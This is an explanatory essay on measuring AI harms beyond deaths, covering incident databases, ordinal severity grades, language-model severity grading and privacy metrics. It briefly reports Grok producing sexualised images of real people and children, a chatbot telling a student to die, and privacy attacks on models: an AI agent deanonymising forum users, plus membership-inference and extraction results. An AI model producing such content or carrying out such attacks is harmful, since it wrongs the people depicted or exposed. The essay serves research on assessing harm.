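# Measuring AI Harm Beyond Deaths: Privacy, Discrimination, Rights, Democracy and Trust

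## Why deaths are the usual measure of serious AI harm, and what they leave out

Discussions of "serious" AI harm tend to focus on deaths because assessors have long-established ways of counting them, while methods for measuring other harms are newer and more disputed. But much of the damage AI systems do is not fatal. They can expose private facts, treat one group worse than another, violate people's rights, weaken democratic practice or lower trust in public institutions.

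### Two events

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a Texas interstate ran into the back of a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai and set off a chain of collisions in which two more drivers died. Both Fords were running BlueCruise, a hands-free system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* documents the investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before impact in either crash. In total, three people died and two had minor physical injuries.

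The other event involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's companies. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get Grok to alter photographs of real people with a short text prompt, and some used it to undress children, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The usual figures are a campaign group's estimate from a sample. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) puts the total at about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including some 23,000 of children. The estimate includes no deaths. Two state attorneys general sued over the images in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

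The crashes killed three people and the images killed none, but the images almost certainly wronged more people, probably thousands more. Neither count is enough to determine which event was worse overall.

Both counts also need care. In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB listed the driver first among the causes. It found that the driver was impaired by alcohol, distracted (probably by a phone), relying too much on the automation, and going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Ford contributed by integrating its speed management badly with BlueCruise. The three deaths are certain, but how many to attribute to the automation is a matter of judgement. The other estimate counts images, and one person may appear in many of them. By December 2026, Vergnolle was giving the figure for children as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's own headline doesn't support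 a number that firm or a category that narrow.

### Harm, risk and severity

A harm is a loss or wrong that a person, group or institution has suffered. A risk is the prospect of a harm, usually defined by combining how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk this way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, uses much the same definition. Severity is how bad a harm is, which depends on its gravity, the number of people it affects and how far anyone can undo it. A casualty count can mean the killed alone or the killed and injured together, so writers need to say which they mean. For the two Ford crashes, the first count is three and the second is five.

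In ordinary usage, an AI incident is a recorded event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to standardise the term with a stricter definition, under which the system must have led, directly or indirectly, to harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats this definition. An event that could plausibly have led to harm is an "AI hazard".

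*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a useful vocabulary for sorting harms, developed from a year of annotating about 100 incidents. Its definition of AI harm has four elements: an entity that experiences the harm, a harm event or "harm issue" (a harm that could reasonably happen but has not), an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently.

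Two of their cases illustrate the test. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI played no part in the crash, so this was not an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber in Arizona killed a pedestrian after its model had difficulty classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians, which made the death an AI harm. The Philadelphia crash falls between these cases because the driver was drunk but the system also let the car speed.

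Hoffmann and Frase then divide harms into tangible and intangible. A tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and later verify with certainty whether it happened. Examples are a death, a broken arm, a lost income and a damaged car. Nobody can directly observe an intangible harm, even when its cause and effects are visible. Their example is a child who comes across a violent video. An onlooker can see the video and the child crying, but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child didn't cry and nobody was watching. Their suggested categories of intangible harm are detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, damage to democratic norms, and infringement of privacy.

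"Intangible" describes the evidence for a harm, but readers can easily mistake it for "slight". Deepfake pornography counts as intangible harm under this distinction, so most of the harm done with Grok does too. A single event can cause both tangible and intangible harm, and one kind can lead to the other, as when psychological harm results in medical bills.

### Why assessors reach for deaths

The most obvious reason for counting deaths is that people agree about them. Hoffmann and Frase found death to be the "most consistently identified harm" among their annotators, who disagreed more often over whether an intangible harm had occurred at all. They report this from experience and give no measured rate of agreement. One case that divided opinion involved a Scottish football club's AI camera, which spent a match in October 2020 following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. This could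 be seen as a harm to the fans, a harm to the referee, or just an annoyance, whereas no one disputes that a fatal crash is a harm. Because of this difficulty, Hoffmann and Frase stopped trying to separate intangible harms that had happened from those that might when they adapted the framework to a public incident database. Those annotations therefore distinguish actual injuries from potential ones, but don't make that distinction for discrimination.

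Deaths are also easier to compare across countries than other harms are. Countries differ in how they register deaths and assign causes, but they mostly agree on what a death is. Other harms depend on local law and custom. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of libel, where interpretations vary so widely that claimants shop for the best country in which to sue. Financial losses are also harder to compare than they seem. Raman and colleagues point out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford may be catastrophic in a poorer one.

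Deaths are also the usual measure because AI risk assessment borrows heavily from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and chemical manufacturing, where the main danger is injury. The ISO/IEC guide's definition of harm suits those fields. It covers injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment, but does not mention privacy, rights or trust. Under that definition, taken literally, the Grok images would count as harm only to the extent that they damaged the victims' health.

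The OECD's wording for AI is broader, but it still treats death differently from other harms. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) list what makes an incident serious. The first item, "the death of a person", is the only one without a qualifying adjective. Harm to health, violations of human rights and harm to property must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A single death therefore qualifies automatically, while someone must judge the seriousness of any other harm. Perset and Aranda call that judgement highly dependent on context and leave it to each jurisdiction.

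These are good reasons for counting deaths, but they concern convenience and reliability. They do not show that death is the only harm that matters, or even that it is always the largest.

### What a death count cannot register

Most obviously, a death count does not distinguish between non-fatal events. A camera that films a bald head and 3 million sexualised images both count as zero. Even in a fatal accident, counting the dead and the physically hurt leaves out psychological injury to survivors and the bereaved. When the NTSB met to consider the Ford crashes, its chair emphasised the word "physical" in describing the two minor injuries.

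Counting deaths also misses harm made up of many cases that are each too small to look like a disaster. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes what happened when the US government adopted ID.me, a facial identification service, for unemployment benefits. The software did not recognise the face of a man called Bill Baine. The app offered him a virtual appointment, but the waiting time stayed at 2 hours and 47 minutes for several weeks. He went months without benefits until a journalist guessed that his internet connection was at fault. The number of people receiving benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after ID.me was introduced. Some of those who disappeared were presumably fraudsters, and it is unclear how many were people like Baine, so the 40% does not measure harm by itself. But the people like him lost money, time and confidence in a public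 service.

Thomas and Bartolo compare this with pollution, following the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. Each release of waste from a refinery may do little harm, but the releases add up. Someone living nearby who develops asthma may never be able to connect it with the refinery. The comparison also applies to deaths, though they don't take it that far. Pollution kills people, and those deaths are hard to count for the same reason. If an AI system wrongly stops people's benefits and this shortens some of their lives, no investigator will list the system among the causes. Death counts are reliable for sudden deaths with a visible cause, but much less so for slow ones.

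Finally, some harms to a society are more than the sum of harms to individuals. Widespread surveillance may make people censor themselves and become less willing to press for social change. This alters a society even if no particular person can show a loss. Thomas and Bartolo make a similar argument about disinformation, which affects even people who never use social media. Their evidence is illustrative, and they concede that it can be difficult, and perhaps not useful, to quantify how far a platform swayed an election. But harms that are this hard to quantify get little weight when assessors rank harms by deaths.

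### Quality of life instead of lives lost

Raman and colleagues write that "our appetites for risk may differ significantly" if intolerable AI risks are described by their effect on "quality of life" instead of the number of lives lost. A footnote lists other possible metrics: physical injuries, casualties, disruption or destruction of infrastructure, damage to property or the environment, privacy breaches, discrimination and oppression, threats to human rights, deterioration of democratic norms, and erosion of trust in society.

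This is more a remark than an argument, and the authors give no data or indication of whether the appetite would grow or shrink. People might become stricter because harms that used to score zero would now count, which seems right for the Grok images. But quality of life can also improve, so a technology that kills a few people a year while making daily life easier for millions could look better on the new measure than on the old one. The authors also make their claim conditional on consensus about the metric, and the referee's bald head suggests how hard that would be to reach. Elsewhere in the paper, they want thresholds (levels of risk at which a developer or regulator must act) to account for both lost lives and declining quality of life, which is a more modest proposal than replacing one with the other.

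### Why grades do not add up

When assessors cannot count a harm, they usually grade it as minor, moderate or major, or on a scale from 1 to 5. These grades are ordinal, which means they rank cases without measuring how far apart they are. A cardinal scale, such as deaths or dollars, also measures the differences, so assessors can add amounts and compare them. People routinely treat grades as if they were cardinal too.

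Raman and colleagues recommend graded severity scales and sketch one for deaths, with bands of 0–10, 11–100 and so on. Suppose the bands continue in this pattern and are numbered 1 to 4.

| Grade | Deaths in one event | Deaths in two such events | Grade of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 11–100 | 22–200 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 101–1,000 | 202–2,000 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 1,001–10,000 | 2,002–20,000 | 4 or above |

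Two grade 2 harms never add up to one grade 4 harm. Grade 2 covers 11 to 100 deaths, so two such harms cause at most 200, and grade 4 starts at 1,001. Reaching grade 4 would take at least eleven grade 2 events, or ninety-one if each caused only 11 deaths. The scale is also coarse at the low end, where the Ford crashes, with three deaths, and the Grok images, with none, both get grade 1.

Adding severity grades is a mistake that is easy to repair for deaths, because the original numbers are still available. Privacy and discrimination harms may have no underlying numbers. If one hospital has two privacy breaches of grade 2, and another has one of grade 1 and one of grade 3, the grades add up to four for each hospital. But the grades only show order, so they could equally be labelled 1, 2 and 10. The totals for the same breaches would then be four and eleven, making the second hospital look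 far worse. Because the total depends on the choice of labels, it doesn't measure harm, and an average of grades has the same defect.

Even when harms are measured in cardinal numbers, comparing their severity takes moral judgment. Two hundred deaths are twice as many as one hundred, but the widely held view that they are twice as bad is a moral claim.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about deaths and other harms often mix up three issues that are better treated separately. The first is measurement, such as how much privacy people lost or how unequally a system treated them. The second is comparison, or how much of that harm, if any amount, is as bad as one death. The third is priority, or whether deaths should still come first in deciding what is intolerable.

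Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A government could measure privacy loss precisely, agree on an exchange rate between privacy loss and deaths for everyday budgeting, and still put preventing deaths first when it sets limits on AI. Someone else could believe that discrimination against a million people is worse than three deaths while admitting that nobody measures discrimination very well. The suggestion about quality of life concerns priority, but it is hard to act on without a good deal of measuring and comparing first. For the Grok images, measurement has barely begun, since the figure in circulation is an estimate of the number of pictures, not people.

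## Defining the harm, counting incidents and grading them

Before counting anything, an assessor has to decide who can be considered harmed, what would have happened without the AI system, how much of the harm to attribute to it, and whether to assess one event or a year of use. The editorial rules of public AI incident databases cover the same decisions, and the databases' totals depend heavily on them.

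### Who was harmed, and compared with what

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of alleged AI harms, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Under the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the harmed party can be a person, a group, an institution, a property interest or a "social system". The editors' terms for harmed interests now include privacy and "epistemic integrity". A deepfake of a candidate might therefore harm one politician, the voters who believed it and the election itself. A simple count of harmed parties would give the politician and the election equal weight.

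To decide whether AI was involved, editors ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. This requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the answer. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an incident involving Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Compared with having no alerts at all, the failure did almost no harm, because nobody would have received a warning anyway. The harm could be enormous if the baseline is a system that worked as Google intended. The first comparison suits a government deciding whether to allow such a system, and the second suits an inquiry into whether Google did its job.

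Comparing a system with a baseline also distinguishes the harm it adds from the number of people it wrongs. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 200 of every 10,000 benefit claims, and the software that replaces them wrongly refuses 300. The software has added 100 wrongful refusals. But if it makes entirely different mistakes, it has wronged 300 people whom the caseworkers would have paid, and spared 200 others. An incident database can record the 300 wrongful refusals, but not the 200 that were avoided, because there was no incident to report.

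Attribution is even harder. The AIID's test, like Hoffmann and Frase's, allows for several causes. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver's drinking passes the test and the hands-free system arguably does too, so the two deaths count in full toward both the AI total and the drunk-driving total. Adding those totals would count the victims twice. An assessor could instead attribute, say, 30% of the deaths to the automation, but no measurement produces that figure.

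### One event or a year of use

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms someone in one of every million interactions. A developer who tested 100,000 interactions before release would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harm. But if the service handled a billion interactions a day, it would cause about 1,000 serious harms a day, or 365,000 a year. Someone who used it ten times a day would have a roughly 1 in 275 chance of being seriously harmed over a year.

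All these figures describe the same system. The rate per interaction is the right one for comparing two chatbots, while the yearly total matters more to a regulator. Neither subtracts the baseline, which is the harm that would have happened without the chatbot. If people would otherwise have used something half as dangerous, only 500 of the chatbot's 1,000 harms per billion interactions are extra.

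Incident databases use neither of these units. An entry in the AIID is a specific event or "traceable episode", of any size. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banning more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images counts as one incident, and so does a woman in Ontario reportedly losing $14,000 to a deepfake cryptocurrency scam. Editors may also record a campaign as one incident and some of its events as separate incidents, if both seem useful. The thousand harms from the imaginary chatbot could appear as a thousand incidents, as one, or as none if nobody reported them.

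### How incidents enter the databases

Members of the public and experts submit reports, often news stories or court documents, to the AI Incident Database (AIID). An editor checks whether the database already covers the event, then adds the report to an existing incident or creates a new one, so a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response does not count as a new incident. The editors do not rule on whether each allegation is true, which is why many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

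The AIID also includes near harms, in which something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. A robot's shutdown after detecting its own abnormal movement usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

Under the OECD's definitions, the bank case would be a hazard, because only events that have actually led to harm count as incidents. The harm must also be one of four kinds: (a) injury or damage to health; (b) disruption of critical infrastructure; (c) violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; and (d) harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD applies these labels in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers cases from the news. For example, it put the use of AI to write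 malicious code for taking over industrial control systems under (b). Privacy violations and discrimination count only under (c), as breaches of rights or law, and a loss of trust in institutions does not clearly fit any of the four.

The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries with different laws can keep comparable records. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own working definition includes near misses.

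The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index. The database's incident numbers give a more recent count. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for August to October 2025 starts at incident 1153, and the editors had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, so they added 466 entries in a year. That total is based on when editors added each entry, and some of the harms are older. The latest batch includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that totals for past years also keep changing.

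The OECD's figures are roughly ten times higher. Its monitor recorded 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, and its recent monthly average was above 300, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. By September 2026 the OECD had collected about 17,600 incidents and hazards. Much of the gap between the two databases must come from how they collect cases, since both are supposed to cover incidents worldwide.

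In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository of AI incidents and controversies. They removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor alone.

### What the counts leave out

Incident counts are probably a poor guide to trends, because the share of incidents that databases catch is unlikely to be steady. The AIID's batch for May to July 2026 contains 148 incidents, and at least a dozen concern political deepfakes in Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. This cluster appeared because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and then worked backwards through the local press. Other countries may have had just as many deepfakes but no editor looking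 for them, and Atherton explicitly warns against reading such clusters as measures of frequency.

The kind of system also affects whether an incident gets reported. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that classifies the AIID's incidents, finds that around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voice or images. These systems may cause half of the harm, but their share may also be inflated, because a deepfake is public and makes an easy news story, whereas a job applicant whom an algorithm scores unfairly may never find out.

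Underreporting is less of a problem when someone has estimated its size. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. None of the AI databases has a similar estimate, so when their totals rise, nobody can say how much of the increase comes from AI doing more damage and how much from journalists paying more attention. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because the amount of AI news also grows for unrelated reasons.

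Company disclosures should be a useful check on press reports. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which companies must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They found 1,901 incidents involving a company that had made filings both before and after the incident. They then sorted both the incidents and the filings into 24 types of risk and looked for matches.

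For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the event or in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, meaning disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80% that same month.

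To test whether this was just because companies disclose few types of risk, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed 29% of the social system harms in advance, but they actually disclosed 1%. Across all types of harm, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it has remained high, at 96% since the start of 2024.

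The study suggests that for harm to democracy and public information, company filings add almost nothing to what the press has already found. It starts from media-based databases, so it shares their bias towards large, English-speaking companies, and five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The findings also don't show that the companies broke the law, since the filings exist to protect investors.

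Diffuse harms are missing from both sources. The AIID requires a specific event, and its editors exclude routine inconvenience. Bill Baine's months without unemployment benefits would probably qualify, because a journalist took up his case. The other people whom the same software failed to recognise would not appear unless someone wrote about them too. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a June 2026 export of 1,498 AIID incidents. Only 24 of them fell under socioeconomic and environmental harms, a heading that is supposed to include effects on employment and inequality. This is weak evidence that such harms are rare, but much better evidence that they seldom take the form of an incident.

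### Grading severity with a language model

In a simple count, an incident with 8,000 wrongful bans carries the same weight as one with a single $14,000 loss, so assessors also grade incidents by severity. Human grading has been slow. Two annotators from Georgetown's CSET independently classified each incident under an earlier scheme, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* shows severity results for only about 100 incidents, 46 of them negligible and six severe.

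The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model instead, and the Initiative reports 1,600 classified incidents. The model grades each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories follow CSET's taxonomy. The other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

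*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool originally worked. A version of Claude Sonnet read the reports, summarised the incident and listed the harms. In a separate step, it rated the severity of each harm using only that structured list, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports led to mistakes.

Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and some were much further off. On a five-level scale, two points is half the distance from negligible to catastrophic. Disagreements were more common in categories that depend on a report's wording than in those that depend on quantities. This is a problem for harms such as discrimination and damage to democratic norms, which are rarely quantified.

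The MIT AI Risk Initiative now makes the stronger claim that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It says that an article is forthcoming, but the Tracker's front page still describes a systematic validation study as unfinished. The claim is also hard to interpret without knowing how well two experts agree. Hoffmann and Frase's annotators often disagreed about whether an intangible harm had happened, and a model could match that level of agreement without being very reliable.

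Allmendinger and colleagues also used a language model to classify incidents, and they did publish its agreement with a human coder. On 100 incidents, Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But their model identified the type of risk, the victims and the companies involved, which is probably easier than judging how bad the harm was.

Even perfectly accurate grades would not show whether one kind of harm is worse than another. Mylius does not claim that a level in one category is equivalent to the same level in another. A 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical harm each mean only "severe, for this category".

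The categories also overlap. The Grok images could count as malicious content, a privacy infringement, psychological harm and child sexual exploitation, so adding up the categories would count the same event four times. An incident is graded "negligible" for a type of harm if that harm was slight or if none was reported. If a newspaper describes what a scam victim lost but not how the victim felt, the psychological harm may well be graded negligible.

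### Computing with grades

Some calculations with ordinal grades are sound, such as finding the median grade or the share of incidents graded 4 or above. Two recent papers attempt more, using indices based on measures of income inequality.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository. Each annotation records the kind of harm and the group that suffered it. The paper ranks nine groups by severity, including artists at 1, workers at 5, users at 6, vulnerable groups at 7, government at 8 and the general public at 9. For each kind of harm, it plots severity against the cumulative share of annotations and takes the area under the curve as its index, AIH. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51.

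This area reduces to a simple formula:

AIH = (average rank − ½) ÷ number of ranks

With nine ranks, a score of 0.85 means the average rank was just over 8, and 0.73 means it was about 7. Taking an average treats every step between ranks as the same size, although Vei and colleagues present the index as depending only on the order of the ranks.

The ranks also depend on who was harmed, not how badly. A worker killed by a robot would count as a 5, and a member of the public annoyed by a fake video as a 9. Political and economic harm came top because it mostly fell on the groups that Vei and colleagues had placed at the top. They describe their order as illustrative. They calculated that the score for political and economic harm can range from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order, and that physical harm has the same range. The ranking of harms hardly changed when they swapped neighbouring groups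 up to five times, which suggests that it is robust to small disagreements over the order, but not necessarily to large ones.

Giudici and colleagues apply a related method, based on the Lorenz curve, to the MIT grades. The curve shows what share of all income goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on. A Lorenz zonoid extends this to several quantities at once. For every possible subset of the observations, it plots the subset's share of the observations against its share of each quantity's total. The points span a solid shape, which is larger when the distribution is more unequal.

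Here the observations are the five severity levels, and the quantities are the numbers of incidents at each level. There are three quantities because the MIT data have separate grades for direct, indirect and inferred harm. A kind of harm therefore scores highly when its incidents are concentrated at one level, whether that level is mild or severe.

Environmental harm ranked first on both of the paper's main indices, scoring 0.461 on relative distance-Gini. Malicious content ranked last, with 0.359. Environmental harm ranked first because almost all of its incidents are at the bottom of the severity scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident has been graded above negligible for direct environmental damage.

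Applying the same formula to invented cases makes the problem clearer. In each row, the direct, indirect and inferred grades are equal.

| Number of incidents | Grades | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All negligible | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | All catastrophic | 0.46 |
| 10 | All catastrophic | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 200 at each of the five levels | 0 |

The index depends only on how incidents divide between the severity levels, so it can't measure the total amount of harm. Multiplying every count by a thousand would leave it unchanged. A kind of harm with 200 catastrophes can score zero, while one with no serious incidents can score 0.46. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that high values do not by themselves indicate greater severity, more incidents or more people affected. They still suggest that the highest-scoring categories may deserve closer examination when people set priorities,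 but it is hard to see why concentration would justify that.

### Measuring systems instead of incidents

Another approach is to test the AI system itself, without waiting for anyone to report a harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 257 computing research papers and found 791 measures of how well AI systems follow ethical principles. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. Seven other principles, including dignity and autonomy, accounted for the rest. The search covered papers up to August 2023, with a few later additions, so the review omits most of the tests that researchers have since developed for chatbots.

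The coverage has more gaps than these percentages show. Rismani and colleagues linked 205 of the measures to harm to social systems, but all of those concerned either a lack of information about how an AI system works or the system's environmental impact, and none concerned political or civic harm. Almost all of the trust measures examined how users interact with an AI system, not whether citizens trust a court or a tax office.

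Unlike incident reports, system measures don't depend on journalists, and other researchers can repeat them. But most of those in the review test the model or its output, not the effects on people. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. The HONEST score, for example, is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. A high score is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many people read the offensive sentences or what effect they had.

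Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. To turn a score into an amount of harm, an assessor would need to know how many people encounter the fault and how often it hurts them. Usage data can supply the first number, but these measures do not provide the second, which is the equivalent of the one in a million assumed for the imaginary chatbot.

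## Measuring loss of privacy

When a company loses customer data, it usually announces how many records were involved. That figure measures exposure, meaning how many records, or how many people's data, became available to someone who should not have had access. It leaves out identifiability, which is how easily someone could single out a person in the data or infer a fact about them. It also leaves out consequences for those people, such as fraud, distress or a change in behaviour. Most research on AI and privacy measures identifiability, because researchers can test it without waiting for victims to come forward.

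### Why the number of records is a poor guide

Suppose one breach exposes a million email addresses and another exposes a thousand named patients' medical files. If one in 50,000 of the email users falls for a scam because of the breach, it has 20 victims. If 3% of the patients had hidden a diagnosis that now reaches their family or employer, the medical breach has 30. These rates are invented, but they show how a breach with a thousandth as many records can harm more people. The harm may also last longer, since people can replace an email address but not a medical history. Many of the email addresses were probably on scammers' lists already, so the leak adds little risk.

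The type of record is also an incomplete measure of lost privacy, because what a record reveals depends on where it came from. In 2015 hackers published customer data from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. An email address in that data revealed much more about its owner than it would on a shoe shop's mailing list.

### Re-identification

People in a dataset can still be identified after their names are removed, because a combination of ordinary facts can be unique to one person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic estimate that zip code, birth date and gender can single out 87% of the US population. Rare facts are especially revealing. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) points out that knowing someone is 100 years old narrows the search far more than knowing they are 21. A rare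 illness also narrows the search, so *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) warns about the risk of identifying volunteers in a brain tumour dataset.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, measure "correctness", the share of people whom a method identifies correctly. In the simplest case, an attacker knows a few facts about each person and guesses at random among everyone who shares them. Someone in a group of four then has a one in four chance of being identified. Each group contributes one correct match on average, whatever its size, so:

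correctness = number of distinct groups ÷ number of people

If 1,000 people fall into 400 groups, correctness is 40%. Correctness drops as the pool grows, because more people share the same facts. In an example from Rocher and colleagues, a method that identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000 would identify about 21% in a pool of 10,000. A re-identification rate therefore means little without the size of the pool. Some data can still identify most people in a very large pool. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimated that four location points would single out 93% of people among 60 million.

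To identify the person behind a unique record, an attacker still has to connect it to a name. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tested how often this works with Google searches, which EU law requires Google to anonymise and share with competitors. They chose 98,501 named people, such as conference speakers and athletes, built profiles of them from public sources and looked for their searches in the data, partly with language models. Google, which had supplied the data, confirmed 93 of the 1,972 suspected matches they submitted.

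The people correctly identified were 0.094% of those targeted, but 4.7% of the matches claimed. The first figure estimates a targeted person's chance of being found, and the second shows how reliable a claimed match is. Google could not determine whether 761 of the claims were correct, and counting them all as correct would raise the share of targeted people found to 0.87%. Another 1,118 claims were wrong, so for every person correctly identified, about 12 were linked to a stranger's searches. These mistakes can also be harmful. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) notes that false inferences can lead to discrimination if people treat them as correct.

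d'Entremont and colleagues concluded that the risk of identification was insignificant, because 0.094% was below their threshold of 0.47%. But the threshold assumes that five teams would attack the data and that the EU's controls on recipients would reduce the chance of an attack. Each confirmed match cost only about €105 in labour, which they concede would not deter a motivated intruder. On the other hand, a typical match exposed just one short search session. The EU's anonymisation rules also protect only the person searching, not the people whose names they type in.

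Lermen and colleagues got a much higher rate. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web access a summary of what each person had posted. The agent correctly identified 226 (67%) and misidentified 25, at $1–$4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify, since these users had not been hiding who they were. They also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had published. It appears to have identified at least nine of the scientists, though nobody could fully verify this.

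The Hacker News rate is about 700 times the rate for Google searches. An agent with a summary of someone's whole posting history has far more information than one looking for a few scattered searches, so neither figure is a general re-identification rate for AI.

### What models reveal about their training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This matters most when membership itself is secret, as with a model trained on an HIV clinic's files. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 fairly small language models to test one of the strongest known attacks. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data.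 AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The attack stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions but reached about 0.8 on a model trained on the same data ten times.

Extraction goes further, by getting a model to reproduce text that it has memorised. Here too the measurement needs a baseline, because a good model can sometimes complete a sentence that it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written later. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

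| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training passages | Exact matches, later passages (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation in the 10-token test could therefore come from text that is easy to predict. The 50-token result is much better evidence of memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) puts the memorised share of training sequences at 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and method.

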